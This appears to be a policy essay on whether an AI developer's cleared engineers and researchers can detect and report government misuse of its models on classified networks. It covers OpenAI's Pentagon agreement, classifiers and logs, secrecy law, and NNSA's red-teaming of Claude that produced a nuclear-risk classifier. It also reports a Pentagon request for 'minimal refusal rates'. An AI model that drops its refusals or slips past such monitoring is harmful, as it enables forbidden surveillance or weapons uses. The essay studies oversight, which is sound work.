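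Real breaches would probably be concentrated. A mass surveillance program, for example, would have its own team, data and managers, and they would tend to work in one place. The developer's staff would probably be less likely to have access to that place, because agencies admit fewer outsiders to their most sensitive programs, and some uses that a developer forbids are likely to be among the most sensitive things an agency does. This could happen without bad faith, but an official who wanted to hide a project from the developer would also know which compartments its staff could enter. With breaches concentrated in programs that staff are less likely to enter, the true chance of detection could be well below 18%.

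A clean review would therefore be only weak evidence that there was no breach. Suppose an executive thought there was a 50% chance of a breach, in the form of a 50-session project in one random compartment, and a 50% chance of no breach. If her staff found nothing, she should lower her estimate of a breach only to about 45%. She could not calculate this without knowing how many compartments used the model.

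The percentages above also assume that staff recognize every forbidden session they review. If they had an independent 50% chance of recognizing each one, the chance of detection would fall from 39% to about 22% for scattered sessions, and from 18% to about 14% for a project in one random compartment. The sessions of a single project may look so alike that a reviewer recognizes either all of them or none, in which case the 18% would fall to about 9%. More training might help, but reviewers would often lack a fact about the work's purpose, and the document containing it could be in a compartment they are not allowed to enter.

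## What engineers posted with the customer can observe

Forward-deployed engineers usually get closer to the people who use a developer's model than its other cleared staff do, because they build the tools those people work with. What they learn about how the model is used depends on their task, and an engineer may know exactly how a system works but rarely see anyone use it.

### Four tasks and what each one shows

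Suppose a military command wants a model to help its analysts search and summarize intercepted messages. The table shows what an engineer posted there would typically do and see.

| Task | What the engineer usually sees | What usually stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the model to the command's data | Names of databases, record formats, a few sample records | Most of the records, and how and why the command obtained them |
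| Building workflows, the fixed steps that turn a question into an answer | What users ask for, the standing instructions to the model, where the answers go | What users type once the tool is running |
| Testing answers | Test prompts, the answers users consider correct, scores | Whether real prompts resemble the tests |
| Fixing faults | Error reports, the sessions affected, sometimes a user's screen | Sessions that ran smoothly |

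An engineer posted with the customer probably learns the most about purpose from building workflows, since analysts have to explain what they want before she can build it. If they asked for a tool that ranked the residents of an American city by how often they attended protests, she would know of the problem before anyone typed a prompt. But many customers just want a chat window connected to their documents, which analysts can use for almost anything without telling her.

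An engineer posted with the customer gets her best view of real sessions when she fixes faults, but those sessions are a poor sample because she sees them only when something breaks. An analyst on a forbidden project can also leave a fault unreported, or reproduce it with harmless text before showing it to her.

She also rarely learns what people do with an answer. A list of buildings might end up in a briefing or a strike plan, and officers may decide which on another network. Senior executives may not know either. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

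The Intercept, a news site, based that article on more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents show that developers can learn a good deal before use begins. Under their July 2025 agreements, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI could receive test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. A test dataset can reveal what a customer wants from a model. If a command sent a thousand questions about identifying people from their phones' locations, the developer would have good reason to ask whose phones they were. But these exchanges concern plans, and analysts may be using the model differently a year later.

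Sometimes another company does the work of the developer's engineers. Fortune (2026) described a handful of infrastructure companies that let defense and intelligence agencies use commercial AI securely. Nicolas Chaillan, founder of Ask Sage, an AI platform used by thousands of Pentagon teams, estimated that this market was worth about $2 billion. If such a company connects the data and builds the workflows, its engineers hear what the analysts want, and they may have no duty to tell the developer.

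Users can also build workflows themselves. A photograph in Vincent's report shows a Pentagon task force teaching sailors in Hawaii in July 2026 to build AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The training was part of the unclassified GenAI.mil program. On a classified network, the same practice would produce workflows that no company engineer had seen.

### What OpenAI promised

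OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the fullest public description of cleared staff as a safeguard. OpenAI published it on February 28, the day after making the deal. The company named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract otherwise allows "all lawful purposes", and the published terms define its limits largely by existing law and Pentagon policy.

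OpenAI said it would protect the red lines in several ways besides the contract. It would deploy its models only in the cloud and keep full control of its safety stack, its name for the safeguards it runs around a model, including classifiers. It also promised cleared forward-deployed engineers "helping the government", with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". (Alignment researchers study whether models behave as their developers intend.)

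An engineer whose job is to help the government may not be responsible for checking it. The researchers might be, but OpenAI's phrase "in the loop" is vague. In discussions of weapons, a person in the loop usually approves an action before the machine takes it, but OpenAI almost certainly did not mean that a researcher would approve every prompt. Elsewhere in the same post, the company said the researchers would "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like studying results and updating safeguards than watching the customer at work.

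The cloud-only rule could help the company's staff see how its models are used. It keeps the models off edge devices, such as drones that run their own software, and on servers where one set of logs can cover many users. Staff with access to those logs would have far more evidence of use than if they had to recover records from scattered equipment, though they would still see only the part of the work that passed through the model.

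OpenAI also claimed that this arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, "including running and updating classifiers". To verify this on a classified network, OpenAI would also need the system to store flagged prompts, and its cleared staff would need permission to read them, learn what the work was for and tell the company.

The post covers only that first step, which is as far as Anthropic got with Claude Gov's monitor. OpenAI may have negotiated better access, but it has not published terms that show this. The technology may also have been unfinished, since Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, wrote that OpenAI "plans to build" the technical enforcement systems.

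On March 2, after public criticism, OpenAI announced additions to the agreement. New wording barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. It also planned a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and its own officials, which could be useful for discussing policy but is unlikely to let OpenAI see any sessions. The company announced nothing new about its cleared staff.

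### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI did not say how many people it would post. The Pentagon has over 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of them used OpenAI's models on classified networks and that the company posted 50 engineers. Each engineer would have about 560 users. If each user ran ten sessions a week and each engineer watched 20, the engineers would see about one session in 280. Even a much larger team could watch only a small fraction of the work directly and would need logs for the rest.

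OpenAI also did not say whether its staff could read those logs. A classifier might show them each flag alone, each flag with its prompt, or only a monthly count. If they saw only a count of 300 flags, they would know that something had set off the classifier, but not whether it was a surveillance program or a few analysts asking about surveillance law.

The company's power to stop a use is also unclear. Its control of the safety stack suggests that it can make a model refuse a request or have a classifier block it, but that doesn't mean an engineer can suspend a project because of what she has learned about its purpose. Either power could conflict with the White House's June 2026 memorandum against letting companies block systems that missions depend on. OpenAI said it could terminate the contract over a violation, but it described no way for cleared staff to report one to the executives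 who would decide.

A contract amendment dated February 27, obtained by The Intercept, provides for OpenAI to embed engineers with the military to help government employees install and use its system. The engineers may be posted to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations in a region or field. Engineers there could be near some of the most consequential uses of the model. The amendment permits these postings but does not show that any have taken place.

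The same amendment has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The section might give OpenAI's researchers access to logs, or it might only describe how the Pentagon oversees its own system. The documents that The Intercept received about Google and xAI contain no such section. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI got better terms, because the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's contracts for classified networks. There is no detailed public account of what OpenAI's cleared staff have done or found.

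### Limits that depend on intent

An engineer who could see an entire session might still struggle to apply the March wording. It prohibits "deliberate" tracking of Americans and "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, and an analyst's intent may not appear in anything he types.

*Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of US Special Operations Command buying location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were Americans, the military would hold sensitive data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without having deliberately tracked any of them. An engineer who connected a model to such a database could easily find American records in it, but could not conclude from this that anyone had broken the agreement.

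Laperruque, who works on surveillance policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, also points out that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already has. OpenAI's wording covers the "use" of commercially acquired data, which could include such searches. But the company has published no definition of tracking or monitoring, so its engineer and a Pentagon lawyer could watch the same search and reasonably disagree about whether it was allowed.

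The exclusion of intelligence agencies looks easier to check, because an engineer may be able to see which offices hold accounts. Laperruque asks what happens in joint task forces that include intelligence staff, or when an intelligence agency asks another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it. In the second case, the account would belong to a permitted office, so the engineer would have to know who requested the work to recognize the agency's involvement.

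### Critics of the agreement and OpenAI's answers

The most relevant criticism came from Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, quoted in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026). She thought the agreement's vague language gave leaders room for maneuver and would let them avoid lying to employees if the Pentagon lawfully used the model without the leaders' knowledge. Cleared staff could make it less likely that leaders didn't know, but only if the staff saw the use and could report it.

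Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied to critics that they put too much weight on a single usage clause. She argued that the law already rules out the worst uses, and that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses". This is a good argument against relying on usage limits alone, because a model that refuses a forbidden request prevents harm even if nobody from the company is watching. But safeguards miss some forbidden requests, and OpenAI would learn which ones only if someone could inspect those sessions.

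An unnamed source in The Verge, cited by Glover, doubted that cloud-only deployment protects much. Mass surveillance needs so much data that it practically has to run in the cloud, and much of the work of finding and tracking a target can happen there too. OpenAI answered that fully autonomous weapons require models on edge devices, which its contract does not cover. Both can be right, because the company could keep its model out of a drone's guidance system while the model helped choose the drone's targets. An engineer who saw only the analysis might not know how closely a human had reviewed the final decision.

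Several former officials expressed doubts in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Brad Carson, a former Army under secretary, did not believe the contract excluded intelligence agencies. He also expected the Pentagon to define "surveillance" too narrowly to cover building files on private citizens. Carson is not neutral, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but he was also the Army's general counsel, so his point about the definition is worth taking seriously. OpenAI maintained that the Pentagon had affirmed the exclusion, and a spokesman later said the signed agreement contained all three red lines, but did not mention the exclusion.

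Another former Pentagon official, who had worked on military AI, said the word "intentional" let the department do much as it liked and then claim a mistake. OpenAI's clarification about "deliberate" tracking does not really answer this, since it also depends on intent. The official also wondered whether even a one-star general could report an abuse without the defense secretary reassigning him. A company engineer would be less vulnerable to reassignment, but she would depend on people who feared it to tell her what was going on.

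Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said that only releasing the contract would settle these questions. Mulligan told one critic that she was not obligated to share contract language with him. When The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, asked for specific terms, a spokeswoman sent links to earlier statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. CNBC reported that Altman told employees Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract. OpenAI's staff might still be able to observe how the Pentagon uses the model, but Hegseth's authority makes it harder to believe that they could stop a use.

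There is also a dispute about which version of the law an observer should apply. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies later. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *All Lawful Use* objects that contract law does not usually work this way. If OpenAI is right, its staff might someday have to judge an analyst's session by rules the analyst no longer follows.

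### Serving a customer and checking it

An engineer who both helps a customer and checks on it has two conflicting jobs. Analysts will show her their work if they think she can make it easier, but will probably show her less if they think she might report them. Her employer wants the customer to renew its contract, and her need-to-know may last only as long as the office she is helping wants her there.

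The same closeness also makes her a useful observer. Someone who has spent six months with a team is more likely to understand an odd request than an inspector who visits twice a year. A developer could keep some of this benefit by having engineers build the tools while separate researchers, who report to a different executive, review a sample of sessions. OpenAI's distinction between engineers and safety researchers might work like this, but the company has not said who reports to whom.

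The customer's wishes can conflict with a safeguard, as they did in a dispute over refusals. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that an updated contract released by the Pentagon called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Both OpenAI and the Pentagon said the document was a draft. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon proposed the language, the company rejected it, and the final agreement does not include it.

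It is still uncertain which account is correct. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. But even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals at some point. This is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's statement that the department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave".

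An engineer posted with the military would be asked all the time to remove the model's refusals. Most of these requests would be reasonable, because a model that refuses to discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal team. But if the company judged her by how quickly she removed refusals, she would have a reason to treat every refusal as a fault, and she might remove one that was correctly stopping a forbidden use.

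Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, sees a wider conflict of interest. Under the 2025 agreements, developers forecast the risks of their own products for the Pentagon, and she told The Intercept that independent assessment would serve the public better. The same objection applies to developers that check their own customers, because a company that finds a serious breach may have to choose between reporting it and keeping a large contract.

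People also move between the customer and the company. OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, said the job could raise conflict-of-interest concerns (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). The hire brings OpenAI closer to the customer that its cleared staff are supposed to help keep within the limits. It does not show that OpenAI would overlook a breach, and Driscoll might understand one better than his colleagues would.

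### Microsoft's digital escorts

An observer also needs the skill to understand what she sees. In July 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported that the "digital escorts" Microsoft used on Pentagon cloud systems often lacked this skill. Microsoft used engineers in China and elsewhere to help maintain these systems, which were unclassified but held sensitive material, including data that directly supported military operations. Pentagon rules barred foreigners from access, so the escorts, US citizens with security clearances, worked on the systems on the engineers' behalf.

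When a system needed repair, an engineer abroad met an escort on a video call, briefly described the repair and sent commands, which the escort copied into the government's system. The escort could in principle refuse a harmful command or end the session and file a report, but many escorts could not tell what the commands did. One advertisement for an escort job offered pay from $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred.

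One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the program, said an escort would not know if a script named "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious. Federal guidance for on-site maintenance already called for escorts who were technically qualified as well as cleared. Indy Crowley, who helped set up the arrangement, said Microsoft had rejected hiring Americans to do all the maintenance because of the cost.

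Microsoft said that the escorts received specific training and that foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the program, pointed to other safeguards, such as audit logs. ProPublica's evidence shows that the escorts were weak observers, but it does not establish that anyone used the arrangement for an attack.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on the Pentagon's cloud systems after ProPublica's story appeared, and the Pentagon opened an investigation, ProPublica later reported. According to ProPublica's follow-up, the program had run for about a decade without Pentagon officials noticing it. Microsoft had filed security plans with the department, but they left out key details of the arrangement.

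Unlike the escorts, an AI developer's engineers would understand the software, but they might know little about surveillance law or how analysts choose targets. An engineer could see that a search through a million phone records ran correctly without knowing whether a court would allow it. Since clearances are slow to obtain, a developer might also be tempted to hire people because they already have them, as Microsoft's contractor apparently did.

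The escorts sometimes provided what Erickson called "a recording and a witness". A developer could build on this by letting its engineers save puzzling sessions on the classified network for a cleared lawyer or safety researcher to review. The engineers would then only have to notice that something was odd, which is much easier than deciding whether it broke the law.

### Training on classified data

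The Pentagon also wants companies such as OpenAI and xAI to train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report based on an unnamed defense official. So far, models on classified networks have processed classified documents without being trained on them. Training on classified data would make a model harder for its own developer to understand.

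The training would take place in data centers approved for classified work, where the Pentagon would combine a copy of a company's model with material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would first test how well models performed with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. It would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases.

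Until now, a developer has at least known how it trained the model it handed over. Under this plan, it would know only part of the training. Its engineers could find that the military version refused different requests or made new kinds of mistakes, without being allowed to see the data that caused the change. The company's tests of its commercial model would become a less reliable guide to how the military version behaved.

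The few employees admitted to the training could learn a great deal about the model's intended use from its training data. A large set of reports on foreign missile sites, for example, would suggest a different use than a large set of Americans' travel records. The employees would learn this before the model reached most of its users, when the Pentagon could still change the plan fairly easily.

Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole Defense Department used one model, people could receive answers containing information they weren't cleared to see, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. A company engineer running tests could likewise be shown material from a compartment she did not have access to. A careful security officer might respond by keeping her away from the model altogether, and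 she would then lose the test prompts and error reports that company engineers can usually count on seeing.

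## What cleared staff may tell their own company

An engineer who notices a possible breach on a classified network usually cannot just report it to her chief executive. She has agreed to keep the government's secrets, and most of the people she works for are not entitled to hear them.

Suppose a cleared developer is repairing a search tool on a Secret network. In one failed session, an analyst had asked the model to match 40,000 home addresses in Ohio against airline bookings. Her company forbids mass surveillance of Americans. She cannot tell whether the analyst was tracking a whole town or looking for two foreign agents under a court order, and she would like someone senior to find out.

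### The engineer's promise to the government

The nondisclosure agreement she signed, Standard Form 312 (SF 312), is a contract between her and the US government, and her employer is not a party to it. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* reproduces the January 2000 version, and later revisions have kept its central promise. She may never give classified information to anyone unless she has officially verified that the government has authorized that person to receive it, or has written permission from the responsible agency. If she doesn't know whether something is classified, she has to ask an authorized official before repeating it.

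The government does not accept altered copies of the form, so a developer cannot have its engineers sign a version with an exception for telling the chief executive.

The promise covers conversations and unmarked information as well as documents. She is liable if she knows, or reasonably should know, that the information is classified and that her action could disclose it. That probably rules out hints, such as agreeing with her manager to send a monthly "no concerns" email and then not sending it. If he learned something classified from the missing email, she would have disclosed it.

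Her duty lasts until the government releases her in writing, even if she has left the company or the information has leaked. If a newspaper reported on the Ohio project, she could not tell her manager that the story was accurate, because ISOO treats confirming leaked information as a further unauthorized disclosure.

People admitted to sensitive compartmented information sign a second agreement that requires prepublication review, meaning they must submit certain material to the government before showing it to others. SF 312 has no such requirement, although ISOO encourages people to ask for a review if they are worried. The duty can be strict. Under a Justice Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), signers had to submit covered material before discussing it with a publisher, a co-author or any other unauthorized person, and failing to do so breached the agreement even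 if the material contained nothing classified. The rule applied to that department's own agreements and was mainly about publishing, but a duty worded this broadly could also cover a memo to an uncleared executive.

Breaking these promises can be a crime. Section 793 of the federal criminal code covers anyone who willfully gives national defense information to a person not entitled to receive it and has reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Section 798 covers disclosing classified information about codes and intercepted communications. Each carries up to ten years in prison, and neither makes an exception for telling one's employer.

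A prosecutor might well decline to charge an engineer who told her boss in good faith, but the government has easier remedies. It can revoke her clearance, which ends her classified work, and it can terminate her company's contract or seek damages from the company, so her employer also has reasons to discourage her from saying too much. ISOO says whistleblower laws do not protect unauthorized disclosures of classified information, but she can take her concern to certain officials and to Congress.

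### Which colleagues may hear it

She can discuss the session with colleagues only after checking that each has both a clearance and a need-to-know. *Safeguarding classified information*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations' rule for contractors, lets a company share classified information with its cleared employees only as necessary for tasks "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract".

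| Person she might tell | May she give the classified account? |
|---|---|
| An engineer repairing the same tool | Yes, if he is cleared for the information and needs it for the repair |
| A safety researcher cleared for a different contract | No, unless this contract also gives the researcher a task that requires it |
| The head of policy, who has no clearance | No |
| A lawyer hired only to represent the company in a lawsuit | Only if the responsible agency specifically authorizes it |
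| An executive at a parent company | Only if the parent has a facility clearance at the right level and the executive needs the information for the contract |

The engineer's best option inside the company may be the senior management official, who must stay fully informed of the facility's classified operations. She could reasonably argue that a possible breach by the customer is part of those operations, since it could end the contract. An agency lawyer might answer that the company's classified operation is repairing a search tool, and that what analysts search for is the agency's business. Her argument would be much stronger if the contract made reviewing sessions part of her job. Even then, the official might not have access to the session's compartment.

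If the chief executive holds that post herself, the report can go straight to her. If someone else holds it, the chief executive may have no clearance, or the board may have excluded her from classified information. The holder could then advise her to end the contract but not tell her why. She might reasonably hesitate to give up a large customer without knowing the reason, particularly since the session could have been innocent.

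Cleared executives are also limited in how they can use the information. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a contractor to have a system for verifying that it uses and keeps classified information only for a lawful and authorized government purpose. This probably allows executives to help the agency investigate its analyst, but almost certainly bars them from using the session as leverage in the next contract negotiation.

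The engineer also cannot keep a private file in case someone asks about the session later. Her working notes must carry a date and classification markings, and the company must destroy them when it no longer needs them. She cannot discuss the session over an ordinary phone, so someone at headquarters who is entitled to hear about it may have to travel to a secure room.

### How secrecy divided Yahoo

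These rules can keep one part of a company from knowing what another part is doing. Yahoo is the best-known example, although there the leaders knew the secret and the security staff did not. In 2015 the company built a program to search all its customers' incoming emails for a set of characters that US intelligence officials had specified, according to Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions* (2016). Yahoo's legal team received the demand as a classified directive. Marissa Mayer, the chief executive, and other executives decided to obey it, partly because they expected to lose a legal challenge.

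Reuters' sources said that Mayer and the general counsel, Ron Bell, had Yahoo's email engineers write the program without involving the security team. The security team found it within weeks and at first thought that hackers had broken in. When Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer, learned that Mayer had approved it, he resigned. He told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. When he announced his new job at Facebook, he didn't mention any problems at Yahoo.

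Reuters relied on three unnamed sources, two former Yahoo employees and a third person who knew of the events. Yahoo called the report "misleading" and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems". That statement was in the present tense, so it did not settle what had existed in 2015. It is also unclear whether the law required Mayer and Bell to keep the directive from Yahoo's security team or whether they chose to.

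If the account is right, Yahoo installed the program without first giving the people most likely to find a dangerous flaw a chance to review it. An AI developer could make the same mistake. If a few cleared engineers adapted a model for an agency without the safety researchers' knowledge, the researchers might mistake the effects for a fault or an attack. They would also be unable to warn the engineers about side effects they would have recognized immediately.

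The Yahoo case differs from the Ohio example because Yahoo received a government order, while a developer sells a product under a contract and can negotiate beforehand over who at the company will know about the work. Yahoo's leaders could at least weigh the government's demand against the company's interests. A chief executive cannot do that if the only person who knows about a session is an engineer forbidden to describe it.

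### Google's cleared team for Project Nimbus

Google planned for a division of this kind. In May 2021 it announced it would take part in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government and military. Amazon is also a supplier under the contract. Google wrote one internal report on the deal before bidding and another after it won. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* is based on both.

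The reports describe a "Classified Team" of Israeli nationals at Google who hold security clearances. The team would receive information from Israel that "cannot be shared" with Google. It would also train with Israeli security agencies and join them in drills based on specific threats. According to the first report, Google's cloud business had no comparable arrangement with any other country.

Members of this team would be on Google's payroll but would know things that their managers could not ask them about. The training and drills suggest that their job would probably be to protect the system from attack, and the passages that The Intercept published do not give them any responsibility for checking how Israel used the cloud. The reports describe what Google and Israel planned, so they do not establish how the team has worked in practice.

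Google expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use its software under Nimbus. It could not restrict which information the Ministry of Defense or the Israeli Security Agency, also known as Shin Bet, moved to the cloud. Secrecy rules cannot fully explain the limited visibility, because the reports described Nimbus as covering unclassified work, with classified work under a separate contract code-named Natrolite. Google did not answer The Intercept's questions about Natrolite.

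Google says publicly that Nimbus is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence. It says that Israeli ministries use its ordinary commercial cloud and agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. This fits the internal reports, which describe Nimbus as unclassified. But Google can state the contract's purpose without knowing what each ministry does under it.

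Before Google signed its contract with Israel, consultants from Business for Social Responsibility, a human rights firm, worried that the company would have little understanding of how its Israeli customers used the technology, according to The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. They recommended checks that customers used the services as intended. They also wanted Google's AI principles written into the contract, but Israel did not agree to that.

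According to the documents, Israel said that Google could suspend customers who violated its terms, but a lawyer at the Israeli Finance Ministry told reporters that the tender did not allow Google to terminate service to the government. Suspending one customer may be different from ending the whole service. But Google would first have to learn of a violation, and a member of the Classified Team who learned of one from information that Israel had restricted could not pass it on.

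Companies may sometimes prefer not to know what their cleared staff know. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that a lawsuit against Google could depend on whether the company "knew or should have known" that its software might contribute to serious abuses. It is unclear whether a court would treat Google as knowing something that only its Classified Team knew. Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights argued that ignorance would not protect a company, and that failing to react to a growing risk would increase its liability. If he is right, a company that accepts an arrangement like this one takes on a legal risk that its managers cannot measure.

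### What can leave the secure room

The Ohio engineer can still generally share unclassified facts with colleagues at her company, unless the contract restricts them. She may also repeat information that the government has officially released. For anything else, she needs a sanitized report, which has the classified details removed so that people without access may read it.

To produce one, she would normally write her account on the classified network. An official with authority over the information would then remove or generalize the sensitive details, confirm that the resulting text was unclassified, and approve its transfer to an ordinary network. The report's usefulness to the company depends heavily on how much detail remains. The table shows four possible accounts, with invented details.

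| What she reports | What the chief executive could do with it |
|---|---|
| The search tool fails on files with more than 30,000 rows | Assign someone to fix it |
| Cleared staff reviewed 600 sessions this quarter and referred 3 to the agency's lawyers | Ask whether the agency has resolved them |
| One session may have breached the limit on surveillance of Americans | Ask the agency's general counsel for an explanation |
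| An analyst matched 40,000 Ohio addresses against airline bookings | Judge how serious the problem is |

A developer may hear a great deal about what is wrong with its product but very little about what people use it for, because the agency would probably release an account of the faults without much trouble and refuse to release an account of the uses.

The two accounts in the middle are worth negotiating over. Even a count could reveal that a secret program exists or how heavily it uses the model, so an agency might insist on rounding the numbers or combining several offices. Unclassified facts can also become classified when combined, if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. An engineer could therefore disclose a secret by sharing individually harmless details in separate conversations.

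The agency also has a conflict of interest, because it would be sanitizing a report about its own possible breach. The executive order on classification forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law or to prevent embarrassment, and cleared employees can challenge a classification they think is improper. But the Ohio project might be properly classified because of its sources or methods, whatever the analyst did with the addresses. And if the analyst broke only a usage limit, he may not have violated any law.

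A developer can reduce this problem by agreeing on the format of the reports before anyone has a reason to hide something. The contract's classification guidance could specify, for example, that the number of sessions reviewed, the number referred and the usage limit involved are unclassified. Cleared staff could then fill in the same short form every quarter. An official would still have to check it but would have less freedom to remove an awkward answer.

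The company also cannot freely publish what it receives. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a contractor disclose without approval that a contract exists, its type, its general subject if unclassified, and usually its total value. Other unclassified information about a classified contract, and information the government has declassified, needs review before public release, so a chief executive who receives a sanitized report of a breach could still need permission to mention it to the press.

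Yahoo's general counsel, Bell, faced a similar restriction after the email story appeared. He wrote to James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, that the company was "unable to respond in detail", Fortune (2016) reported. Yahoo's own leaders reportedly knew the full circumstances, but Bell had to ask Clapper to explain them publicly, confirm whether the order existed, and declassify all or part of it. Clapper's spokesman said only that the office would reply to Yahoo directly.

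### How nuclear secrets became a safeguard

Sanitized information can be very useful when the government wants the developer to have it. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether people could misuse Claude to help build such weapons. Its experts red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, meaning they deliberately tried to make the models fail, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

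The results were sensitive because a list of Claude's most dangerous answers could help someone build a weapon. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had disclosed no findings as of November 2024, given the nature of the work. Anthropic's later announcement describes the safeguard that came out of the tests but not their findings.

After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the list came from those tests. Anthropic said NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company's team. This let the company use the experts' findings without receiving everything they knew.

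Anthropic turned the list into a classifier for its commercial traffic. It had to test the classifier without exposing its users' conversations, and NNSA could not reveal some of its own information. So Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts their number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

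In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were weapons prompts. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that made no errors on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag 3 or 4 in every 100. On real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic caught these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running.

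The partnership is good evidence that a government can turn classified knowledge into something uncleared engineers can use. But the list came only after a year of testing, and both sides wanted the result. NNSA was looking for misuse by the public, so a good safeguard served its mission. An agency that might have broken a usage limit would have to put similar effort into documenting its own mistake.

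A developer could still borrow the method. An agency might write artificial prompts that resemble the hardest requests on its network, without copying any real one, and let the developer's uncleared researchers test the model on them. The researchers could learn that the model does badly on requests about Americans' travel and improve its safeguards. But they would not learn whether anyone had made such a request, which is what the engineer in the Ohio example wants her company to know.

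### Putting cleared directors on the board

A company can give some of its directors access to the classified information instead of bringing it out. Several defense firms have done this by creating board committees for classified business. Lockheed Martin's *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter*, amended on October 9, 2026, requires at least three independent directors with appropriate clearances, none of whom may be an officer or employee of the company. They review the risks and internal controls of classified programs and assess how artificial intelligence and other new technologies affect those programs. They can also investigate any matter within the committee's remit.

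At an AI developer, a committee like this would have a clear advantage over a single cleared executive, because its directors would not depend on the contract for their salaries or bonuses and could meet without management, as Lockheed's committee does. If they were entitled to hear about the Ohio session, they could ask the engineer what she saw, ask the agency what the analyst was doing, and decide whether the company should act.

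The directors would still need access to the particular information. Lockheed's charter states that some programs have special access requirements and limit how many people can have access. The company will request access when the committee needs it for its duties, but the committee doesn't have to maintain it continuously. This works when directors already know which program concerns them, but they have no reason to ask about a program they have never heard of, and the engineer may not be allowed to tell them about it.

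Cubic's *Classified Business Oversight Committee* describes a similar body at another defense firm and acknowledges that compartments may limit what its members can learn. At least two-thirds of the committee's members are directors, and the rest may be executives. The committee reviews classified programs with special operational or reputational risks. This remit is closer to what an AI developer would need, because a customer's breach of a usage limit might damage the developer's reputation even if the developer lost no money on the contract.

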